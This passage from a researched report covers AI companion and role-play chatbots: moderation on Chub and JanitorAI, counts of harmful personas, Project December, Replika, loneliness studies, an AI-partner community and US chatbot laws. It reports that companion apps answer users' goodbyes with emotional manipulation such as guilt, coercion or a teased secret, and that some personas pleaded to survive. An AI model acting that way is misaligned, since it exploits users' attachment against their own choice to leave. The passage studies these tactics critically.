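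Judging by the rest of its answers to eSafety, Chub had little means of enforcing anything. It had no dedicated safety or moderation staff. It checked what users typed against a list of forbidden words on 56 per cent of its models and did not check any model's output. Its terms did not mention self-harm. Volunteers outside the company had adapted all of its models from existing ones, and Chub had trained about half of them further. It was, however, the only one of the four companies that did not use people's conversations to train its models. eSafety did not test these answers, but Chub had little reason to invent unflattering ones.

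Chub blocked all Australian users on 1 October 2025. eSafety counts this among the results of its inquiry, but the formal notice is dated 16 October, so it cannot have prompted the block. Chub may have been responding to earlier contact with the regulator or to Australia's upcoming rules on age checks. Before the block, Australians who searched for certain characters saw a message that cited the law and recommended a way around the restriction, which suggests that Chub was not eager to comply.

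Few Australian children seem to have lost access. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, about eight respondents (0.4 per cent) had ever used Chub. Chub remained available elsewhere, and the block did not affect cards that Australians had already downloaded.

### JanitorAI's rulebook

JanitorAI also has a history of loose moderation. Weiss and Sternlicht reported in 2024 that people could easily start sexual role-play with child characters on the site, and that its founder had added safeguards or planned to. By 2026 JanitorAI had a long set of written rules. Its *Characters & Personas* guidelines restrict the site to adults, impose a permanent ban on anyone moderators reasonably suspect of being under 18, and prohibit underage personas in all circumstances.

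JanitorAI's *Violence* guidelines allow stories about sexual abuse and non-consensual sex if the scenario is strictly fictional, does not encourage such behaviour in real life and carries a warning. Builders may not recreate real cases or depict real victims. Characters in sexual stories must be capable of consent, even when the story depicts non-consensual sex. The *Hate And Discrimination* page therefore excludes characters with mental disabilities that would prevent them from consenting in real life. Zombies in these stories must also be able to think and communicate.

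A second kind of consent concerns the user. JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings* rules require a "Dead Dove" tag and a specific warning on cards about abuse, self-harm, slavery, organised crime and other difficult subjects. Graphika traces the tag to fan fiction, where writers had borrowed a joke from the television comedy *Arrested Development* about a bag labelled "dead dove, do not eat". Anyone who opens a bag with that label cannot complain about the contents. JanitorAI has made this custom a rule that its moderators enforce. The warnings give users far more information than people who met Jenny18 or MGonz had, but JanitorAI requires them only for themes the builder wrote into the card.

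JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* page sets strict and very detailed rules. It prohibits characters based on real crimes, living politicians, terrorists, or the victims of violence and their families. A builder may write about the mafia but not Cosa Nostra. The page generally allows scenarios set in the First World War, but it bans those set on Second World War battlefields and any about wars that began later. The stated reason is that scenes with Second World War soldiers could "generate problematic content", so the rule addresses what the model might add to a harmless description. The detail does not always make the rules clearer. The page forbids real dictators, "past or present", but gives Julius Caesar, who held the title of dictator, as an example of a permitted character.

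The rules on hate allow orcs to despise elves and a gay character to struggle with his own prejudice, but not a "racist uncle" written as a joke. Slurs may appear only inside a character's definition, and only for limited purposes. Using them in a profile, title or public comment, where other users would see them, leads to account restrictions. A builder may say that a character was written for a female persona, but not that men can't use it.

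### How JanitorAI enforces the rules

JanitorAI says in a welcome note to its *FAQ* that it has more than 1.4 million public bots. Users can report a bot with a button on its page, and moderators decide what to do. Under the site's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, moderators can delete a character or close an account without warning, and they give only a general reason. If a tag is missing or misleading, they normally correct it and leave the bot up, unless the builder keeps mistagging bots.

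According to the glossary, moderators' decisions are final, although JanitorAI had told users in October 2025 that they could appeal any of them. In the same statement, JanitorAI said it does not discuss individual cases in public because a label such as "child exploitation" might be wrong and could reach someone's workplace or bring them threats. It also admitted that it was "not satisfied with the way things are". Builders could not republish a corrected bot and had to make a new one, the site itself had no appeals process, and moderators needed faster tools to deal with reports.

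Privacy is a reasonable ground for keeping moderation decisions confidential, but outsiders then cannot tell whether moderators treat similar bots alike. Wikipedia's editors settled their dispute over HagermanBot on public pages, whereas JanitorAI publishes only its rules. Those rules are good evidence of what the company has decided to forbid, but they provide almost no evidence of how much forbidden material remains.

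### What Graphika counted

Graphika looked for harmful personas on five sites: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Its analysts searched each site for keywords related to sexualised minors, eating disorders and self-harm, and hateful or violent extremism, and recorded characters that were active on 31 January 2025. To study the people who build these personas, they also collected the 20,000 most popular recent posts from each of eight Reddit communities and read public discussions on Discord and the message board 4chan.

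The researchers found more than 10,000 personas that presented sexualised minors, nearly all of them on Chub. They counted 7,140 characters on Chub labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage in sexual scenarios, though the two groups may overlap. They found just over 100 on the other four sites. Extremist characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any site. These included six versions of Adolf Hitler, several school shooters and at least three characters based on George Floyd, whom Minneapolis police killed in 2020. The Floyd characters were apparently made for users to abuse.

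Graphika gives no total for personas related to eating disorders and self-harm, but describes two types that people in those communities had built. A "buddy" praised the user for not eating and claimed to be doing the same, while a "coach" insulted and shamed the user. Both are emotional manipulation that the user has asked for. Labels would not help these users, because they use them to find the characters.

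The counts come from keyword searches, which find only what builders have labelled, and builders have a reason to avoid a label where a site forbids it. Chub's lead is partly a result of its openness, though labelling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Graphika does not say how many cards Chub held in all, so the share is unknown. The problem did not necessarily grow twentyfold after Weiss and Sternlicht counted 500 scenarios, since the two teams searched in different ways. Graphika's analysts did not talk to the characters that sexualised minors, so the study documents what people built but not what the models then wrote.

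Graphika also found that builders had their own norms. Reddit users who made adult characters generally agreed that nobody under 18 should be on the sites that hosted them, apparently influenced by Sewell Setzer's death and the stricter moderation that followed. Builders disagreed about which sexual scenarios went too far. Some thought characters who looked like minors were unacceptable, whereas contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Like the Loebner Prize, that board's weekly contests for new cards helped to set a community's aims, and some had themes that invited builders to sexualise minors.

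A few Reddit users were troubled because a character had seemed conscious to them, and others generally replied to correct the impression. Newcomers got a similar warning from their peers about Julia, but the Reddit replies reach only people who have already begun to wonder and are willing to ask strangers.

### Small sites and the users they attract

Character.AI's restrictions led Lore to found Chub and have since helped other developers find customers. After Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters, teenagers went on Reddit to ask for alternatives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reviewed dozens of companion and role-play sites and interviewed four developers, reported in June 2026 that small sites were competing for these teenagers. Dennis Colley, who runs a site called HereHaven from Canada, said it would be stupid not to take advantage, and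 that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong got the first 10,000 users of his site, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few people on TikTok.

EFnet's bot owners also moved to permissive servers, though their bots still turned up in the same channels. Character.AI, by contrast, no longer has to deal with users who leave, and has no further reason to care what happens to them. The developers' accounts show that some users left for laxer sites, but the number is unknown. Others may have given a false age or stopped altogether.

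Many of the sites asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, had raised its minimum age from 13 to 16 but thought stronger checks would only drive users away. He and his wife read the conversations their software flags. One character the Bureau found on the sites it reviewed was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks. When the Bureau interviewed him, it had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month. The site's claims that conversations were encrypted and stayed between users and their companions were false. Campo could read every message and see every photograph, and his software had tagged about a third of the photographs as "intimate". He told the Bureau that he found people's trust in websites scary and that he needed to encrypt everything soon.

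Campo had also automated the kind of unsolicited message that Darius Kazemi's etiquette was meant to prevent. If a user stayed away for several days, the system emailed them a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" This combines the two problems, because the software has to go through a private chat to write the affectionate line. Seewa allowed ten free messages a day, so a user who came back in response would soon have to pay.

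Large apps use similar tactics. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 farewells on six of the most downloaded companion apps. In 37.4 per cent of them, the app replied with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was missing out. In a follow-up study, these replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. This is much better evidence than four interviews, but it concerns the biggest apps. Nobody has measured how common the practice is on sites like Campo's.

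OpenCharacter let people use their own models, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed. Luong could still read the conversations, which he called "quite disturbing", because they passed through his site whichever model produced the replies. He estimated that the average user spent half an hour a day there and the top one per cent spent three or four hours. The site had 100,000 users by his count, and he has since sold it to a buyer whom the Bureau does not name. Users of a one-person site therefore face the same uncertainty over their chats as Character.AI's users, but do not have 42 attorneys general objecting on their behalf.

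Regulators have mostly targeted larger services. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into age checks on Joi.com, a companion site, according to MLex's *AI companion website Joi.com probed by UK regulator over age-verification duties* (2026). JanitorAI had blocked British addresses by August 2025 because it had not introduced age checks, according to its *FAQ* (2025). A site with 400 users can easily escape notice. Even if a regulator finds it, there may be no rule against its worst practices, because manipulative design is not in itself illegal in Britain. Australia's lower house, however, has voted for rules covering chatbots that encourage dependence in children, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

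### What a model's licence can do

Most of these sites did not train a model from scratch. In 2024 the founders of eight of them, including Chub and JanitorAI, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models. The developer of an open-weight model might therefore seem well placed to set rules for everyone downstream, using three documents. A model card, which is unrelated to a character card, describes the model and its risks. An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with the model, and a licence gives them the legal right to use it.

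In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the model cards for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. All but two models had one, and 85 per cent stated a licence, but only 21.2 per cent mentioned an acceptable use policy. A model's popularity did not predict how well its developer had documented the risks.

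Even a clear policy may not bind anyone. About 61 per cent of the models came with a permissive open-source licence, most often Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and pass on the model for any purpose. If the developer also publishes a list of forbidden uses on its website, a builder can argue that the licence already permits them. Qwen, a family of Chinese models that makes up almost a fifth of the sample, is in this position. Its model cards do not mention its usage policy, and American courts have often declined to enforce terms that a person had no real notice of. Such licences also rest on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

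Meta avoided the conflict by writing its own licence for Llama 2, which prohibited child exploitation. Chub built its chat service on that model anyway. A Meta spokesperson told Weiss and Sternlicht that the company could revoke a developer's licence or go to the police, but gave no example of it having done either. A company that rents out a model sees the requests and can close the account, but a developer usually doesn't know what people are doing with a model they have downloaded.

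Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety section for model cards, a common template for use policies, and a version of the Apache licence with the policy built in. They concede that enforcement would still be difficult and rely partly on sites like Hugging Face to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Hugging Face has moved a little in this direction. After discussions with the Australian regulator, it changed its terms to require anyone who uploads a powerful model to take steps to prevent child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026).

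For personas, a licence works much like robots.txt. It can influence a business that cares about its reputation, and it gives a distributor grounds for removing a model, but it will not stop someone who is prepared to ignore it. Better model cards might help conscientious builders more. Chae and colleagues complain that current cards contain vague warnings and rarely show how a model behaves in role-play or over many turns, which is what Wren's creator would need to know. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether any of these measures reduces misuse.

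### The case for private use

Many people who use these tools are adults making up stories for themselves, and there is a good argument for leaving them alone. Someone who writes a card, loads it on their own computer and talks to the character has not deceived or pestered anybody. No builder can read or publish the log. The software makes no money from keeping the user up late, so nobody has a motive to make the character beg them to stay, although a model can still produce clingy lines if the card describes a jealous lover.

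Local use also protects people who have become attached to a character. The man who built Demonica could save his script but not the Personality Forge engine that ran it. With a character card and a downloaded model, a user can keep both parts, and a company's bankruptcy or change of policy can't alter the character or cause the conversations to be auctioned. Small companion sites offer much less protection. Their users accept weak safeguards in return for freedom, and a stranger can read what they write.

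Some hosts already treat private and shared material differently. Latitude, which makes the text game AI Dungeon, says in its *AI Dungeon Guidebook* that it never moderates unpublished stories but applies its community guidelines to anything a player shares. This protects other users, who did not choose to see the material, and means the company does not have to read private fiction. The policy does not help a player who is in trouble. Someone who runs a model on a home computer has no host at all, so nobody would ask a 14-year-old who installed the software for their age.

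Privacy doesn't settle every case either. In early 2024, discussing sexual role-play with child characters under American law, Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania, told Weiss and Sternlicht that it would be hard to impose liability on somebody acting out fantasies at home with no real people involved. Two other academics agreed. Australia's legal definition of child sexual exploitation material covers text and AI-generated material. The experts disagreed about the effects of such chatbots. The psychiatrist Jacob Appel thought they might protect real children by giving people another outlet, while the criminologist Paul Bleakley feared they would make abuse easier to approach. Appel said it was too early for firm conclusions, and neither cited a study.

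The argument for privacy is much stronger for ordinary adult fiction, and it weakens once the builder shares the card. Strangers will then use it with models the builder has never tried, and some of them will be younger or more vulnerable than the builder imagined. The builder cannot take the card back from them, so the builder should check it and label it honestly before uploading it.

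## Attachment and loss: Project December, Replika and communities of people with AI partners

Most people who become attached to a persona do not run the model themselves, so a host can change or remove the character. They usually know that it is a program, so disclosing this does little to protect them. Their risks are that a bot exploits their affection, that long use leaves them lonelier, or that the character disappears.

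### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, opened the website Project December in the summer of 2020. Visitors could write their own personas and run them on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model then available only to selected testers. Rohrer was not a selected tester but had received a login from a follower on Twitter.

*The Jessica Simulation*, a 2021 article in the San Francisco Chronicle, explains how Project December worked. A builder typed a name, a sample of something the bot might say, and a paragraph describing the two sides of the conversation. Character cards now hold much of the same information. An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. The user decided how many credits to give a bot before the first message and could not add more later. When the credits ran out, the chat ended and the site wiped the bot's memory. Rohrer set this limit to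 control his computing bills.

In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old writer living north of Toronto, used Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease almost eight years earlier. He supplied a few of her old messages and spent an hour writing an introductory paragraph for the chat, which described a conversation between "grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost". The first chat lasted ten hours, with breaks for sleep. The bot made mistakes, such as calling Jessica's sister "our daughter", but they reminded Barbeau of how confused Jessica had been near the end of her illness.

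In *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated version of the article's last chapter, Fagone (2021) describes Barbeau as always conscious that he was using the technology to trick himself. Barbeau never believed that he had reached a ghost. Fagone thinks the chats eased Barbeau's survivor's guilt, but this rests on Barbeau's account of his own feelings. The transcripts are more trustworthy than most chat logs. With Barbeau's permission, Rohrer sent Fagone the account records, and the dialogue stored on the site matched Barbeau's copies down to the punctuation.

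The first chat left the bot with 55 per cent of its life, so Barbeau kept later ones short. Restarting it would not have recreated the same character, because Rohrer had set the model to vary its replies. Barbeau had also read pleas to be saved from Samantha, one of the site's ready-made personas, as its credits ran out, and he did not want a bot with Jessica's name to end that way. Users could not add credits to a running bot, so the pleas could not get him to buy more for it, but they disturbed him even though he was not fond of Samantha.

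He told Jessica's family about the persona only when the Chronicle asked him for an interview. Her mother was glad if it comforted him but avoided the transcript. Jessica's sister Amanda recognised something of her texting style in it but doubted that it was a healthy way to grieve. Amanda asked whether a user who lost access to such a bot would have to grieve again.

### The dispute with OpenAI

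Project December lost access to GPT-3 within about two months of the article. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer either to dilute the project to prevent misuse or to close it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. When he refused the tool, OpenAI cut him off. Futurism describes the same ultimatum and cites Rohrer's interview with The Register, so the terms seem to be known mainly from his account.

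OpenAI had reasons to act. It had warned in 2019 that such models could produce deceptive or abusive language on a large scale, and Rohrer had given the public access through a borrowed login. Barbeau found no rule on the site against simulating real people. A grieving person could be alone with a model that might say something cruel, and nobody would know. Rohrer himself called GPT-3 "potentially dangerous" and worried about users losing touch with reality.

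On the other side, Barbeau had deceived nobody and believed that the chats had helped him. Rohrer thought that open-ended conversation with a computer was worth exploring, and he normally avoided looking at users' conversations to protect their privacy. Monitoring would have put software in the middle of exchanges as intimate as Barbeau's, though a tool that detected only talk of suicide would have intruded far less than one that recorded everything.

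Rohrer also offered personas on GPT-2, an older model that he ran on rented servers, so OpenAI could not switch it off as it could GPT-3. The people who had built personas on GPT-3 stood to lose them but had no say in the dispute.

### Replika in February 2023

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, its app that gives each user a single companion. Companions that had answered sexual messages in kind began to deflect them, including messages from people who had paid for a romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority was putting pressure on Luka at the time and later fined it. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

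De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that users reported "grief-like responses" to the removal. In earlier research on the update, De Freitas and other co-authors linked users' mourning to a feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual. Complaints come from the people most upset, so they do not show how many of Replika's users grieved. The update removed both sex and the companion's familiar manner, and it is hard to tell which loss hurt more.

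Luka restricted sexual content in existing relationships, where the change could look as though a partner had lost interest. A host can have good grounds for such a restriction, but applying it at first only to new users, or giving users a date and an explanation, would have avoided some of that confusion.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of companion apps' replies to goodbyes from simulated users. They had the language model GPT-4o exchange four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people classified the replies.

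The rate of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The 37.4 per cent average excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2 per cent.

The audit shows how the apps behaved after a very short chat, but not how often an established user gets such a reply. It also doesn't establish whether the host or the character's builder was responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the pleas may have come from the way a builder described a character, for example as a possessive boyfriend. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, at least shows that a host can avoid such pleas.

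De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then send a farewell. The software gave each person one of six replies at random, and the person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Time stayed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
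| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Because people were randomly assigned different replies, the replies must have caused the differences. The often-quoted increase of "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold at most, which was less than an extra minute and a half.

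People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint of an untold secret made them curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, as MGonz's replies had done to the man at Drake University. Among 250 people who kept typing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. Guilt had no measurable effect, but these were paid participants who had talked to Jessie for a quarter of an hour. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

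In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and judged the fictional company behind it. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The promise of "one more thing" hurt the company no more than a neutral goodbye did. Customer disapproval is therefore unlikely to stop this tactic, which keeps people longest, so a host or regulator would have to prohibit it.

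### Loneliness and dependence

Some evidence favours AI companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after their sessions than before, and they underestimated how much it would help. The published version (2026) reports that companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. Loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group without the chatbot, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring.

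Relief right after a chat may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to text another new student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a better mood than journaling did, but it did no more than journaling to reduce their loneliness, and it did not make them lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

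In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people are affected by a chatbot that acts more like a friend. They found a pattern in an open-weight model's internal activity that went with friendly, relationship-seeking replies. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

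At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. However, the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, because the warmest put people off. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference, so memory may matter less to attachment than one would expect.

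After a month, the warm versions had neither improved nor harmed people's emotional health or social lives. Kirk and colleagues found a possible sign of dependence in 23 per cent of participants, who grew sadder at the end of conversations even as they liked the AI less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, and the figure was about one in 11 when a warm version was combined with emotional topics. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

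Another trial suggests that "addiction" is too strong a word for ordinary use of companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared talking to a companion with playing word games, each for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the follow-up of the trial's 183 participants and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

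These trials lasted four weeks at most, and the researchers supplied the chatbot. Surveys can follow people for much longer and include those who chose their own companions, but they are worse at separating cause from effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

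In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being, but it did predict heavy use later, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was tiny. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, roughly the threshold for the top sixth of users, would have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later than an average user.

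Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so a person who became depressed might have stopped going out and then turned to a chatbot. Heavy users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the results may miss some of the people most affected.

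The average may also hide a group who fare worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. They may have been unhappier to begin with, but a host's decisions also matter most for them.

### How r/MyBoyfriendIsAI governs itself

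People with AI partners also look to each other for help. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members. Despite its name, the community welcomes people with AI partners of any gender. Most of the partners in the posts ran on general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT came up in 36.7 per cent of posts, compared with 2.6 per cent for Character.AI and 1.6 per cent for Replika. More members described starting their relationship unintentionally, while using a chatbot for something else, than described looking for an AI partner.

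The community describes itself as restricted, which on Reddit normally means anyone can read it but only approved members can post. It admits only adults and bans AI partners depicted as minors. Posts must be at least 95 per cent human-written, except in designated threads. Sensitive posts need a content warning, and members should report quarrels to the moderators instead of joining in. The moderators forbid debate about whether AI is sentient because it "tends to derail what the community is about".

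Members give each other a lot of practical help. About one post in six concerned a partner that had changed or vanished after an update, particularly when OpenAI moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Experienced members advised others to save important conversations and to have the partner describe its own way of speaking, then paste that description, in effect a character card, into a new chat. The hobbyists on Robitron had exchanged technical advice in much the same way, and had also tried to reach Chris McKinstry when he posted his suicide note.

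Few posts in the community warn others about risks. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classified only 1.9 per cent of posts as warnings, compared with 28.5 per cent as seeking validation. Some members might have needed a warning, since 9.5 per cent of posts described emotional dependence and 4.6 per cent some confusion about reality. One member, who relied on a companion to avoid self-harm, wondered whether they had come to the community looking for an echo chamber.

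The low figure does not prove that members suppress warnings. The researchers collected 1,506 of the most popular posts, a sample that favours cheerful posts and leaves out any warnings in the replies. They used a language model to classify the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model. The same limits apply to the favourable findings, such as the 25.4 per cent of posts that reported a clear benefit and the 3 per cent that reported clear harm.

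The ban on discussing sentience can protect members by stopping them from encouraging each other to believe that a partner is conscious, but it can also isolate them by stopping anyone from talking them out of that belief. A month with a warm chatbot made Kirk and colleagues' participants somewhat more inclined to think that AI can be conscious. In the MUDs, a player could tell a newcomer "it's a program" and leave them to decide what to do. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already know that their partners are programs. They might instead need a warning that a partner is crowding out friends or that a company is profiting from their attachment, which is much harder to hear from a stranger.

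Outsiders have mostly insulted the community's members. Some members discovered the community through hostile posts elsewhere on Reddit, and others complained that harassment had driven vulnerable people away. Keeping outsiders out is a reasonable response, but the moderators could also set aside a regular thread where members who want to cut down or leave could talk without first having to defend the idea of an AI partner.

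### When a persona changes or closes

Leira missed Julia when the robot was offline. A company that sells companionship owes its users more than Julia's builder owed Leira, because the company encourages the attachment and earns money from it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that developers bear some responsibility for the distress their updates cause and should find ways to preserve continuity. Suppose a site that hosts Wren, the retired ferry captain, plans to replace its model or shut down.

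The site should first give users an end date, roughly as Project December did by showing how much life a bot had left. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants knew when their access would end, and 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Few felt worse afterwards, though almost 16 per cent of those with the coldest version did. This suggests letting Wren say a friendly goodbye in character rather than using a system message. He should not plead, and the site should not use his departure to sell a subscription. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to an older model.

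Advance notice of a change will not prevent grief and may only make it start sooner. In some cases, such as when a persona is encouraging users to harm themselves, a host should act at once and can explain the change afterwards.

Users should also be able to take their conversations with them, as Barbeau did using Project December's export function. Exporting the character is harder. Wren's description may belong to a builder who never agreed to share it, and a different model will produce a different Wren even from the same description. A host that uses an open-weight model can at least tell users which one it is. A host with its own model could keep the old version running for a while, so that users can compare it with the new one and move when they are ready. Users should also have a real option to delete their chats, because a host that runs out of money may offer them for sale, as Character.AI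 did in its bankruptcy.

A host may close a chatbot because of the same users who will most need help afterwards. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot for entertainment and found that many of its users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness or expressed thoughts of self-harm, and a few talked to the bot incessantly. Shutting it down, as the founders did, was probably responsible, but it also took the bot away from people who had been confiding in it. A host in this position can give users details of crisis services before the bot closes, keep a person available to answer messages for some weeks, and direct users to others who have lost the same character. A hobbyist with 400 users could not staff a helpline, but could announce a closing date, add a download button and provide a list of telephone numbers.

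## Companion-chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

New York and California passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and ten more states had followed by September 2026. These laws mainly require hosts to disclose that a chatbot is artificial and to respond when someone mentions suicide, and most add protections for minors. Neither New York's nor California's law requires a host to warn users before it shuts a chatbot down.

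### California's 2019 bot law

California already had a narrower rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase, a sale or a vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

Few of the early hobbyists would have broken this law. Julia, MGonz and AOLiza misled people, but their builders weren't selling anything or seeking votes. The law places the duty on whoever uses the bot and expressly places none on providers of online platforms. It also gives deceived people no right to sue, although Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a law firm's note, suggests that they might try to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

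A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have gone much further. It would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when someone asked if it was human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* analysis. Julia never gave Barry a direct answer to that question. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records.

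### New York reminds everyone

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these three features with "and", the owner of a site that wipes the memory of Wren, the ferry captain, after every chat could argue that Wren is not an AI companion in New York.

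The operator, meaning whoever operates or provides the companion, must notify users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues, but the opening notice is required only once a day. The rule applies to adults as well as children, even if they already know they are talking to a chatbot.

The operator must also make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Under the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law gives users no right to sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

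### What California requires under SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a broader definition. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The operator is the person who makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in California. The main duties are:

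- **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial.
- **Crisis protocol.** The operator must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. It must publish the details.
- **Known minors.** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours it must remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
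- **Reporting.** From July 2027 the operator must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Under SB 243, an operator may not have to tell an adult who chats with Character.AI's Oscar Wilde that the character is AI, because no reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. When the law does require that notice, it does not prohibit the character from contradicting it. The law's duties to minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask users' ages.

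Most of the AI partners that people discuss on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI run on general-purpose chatbots, which New York and California may treat differently. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California exempts bots used *only* for such work, which would be hard to claim for ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which of their products SB 243 covers. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

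### Adam's Law

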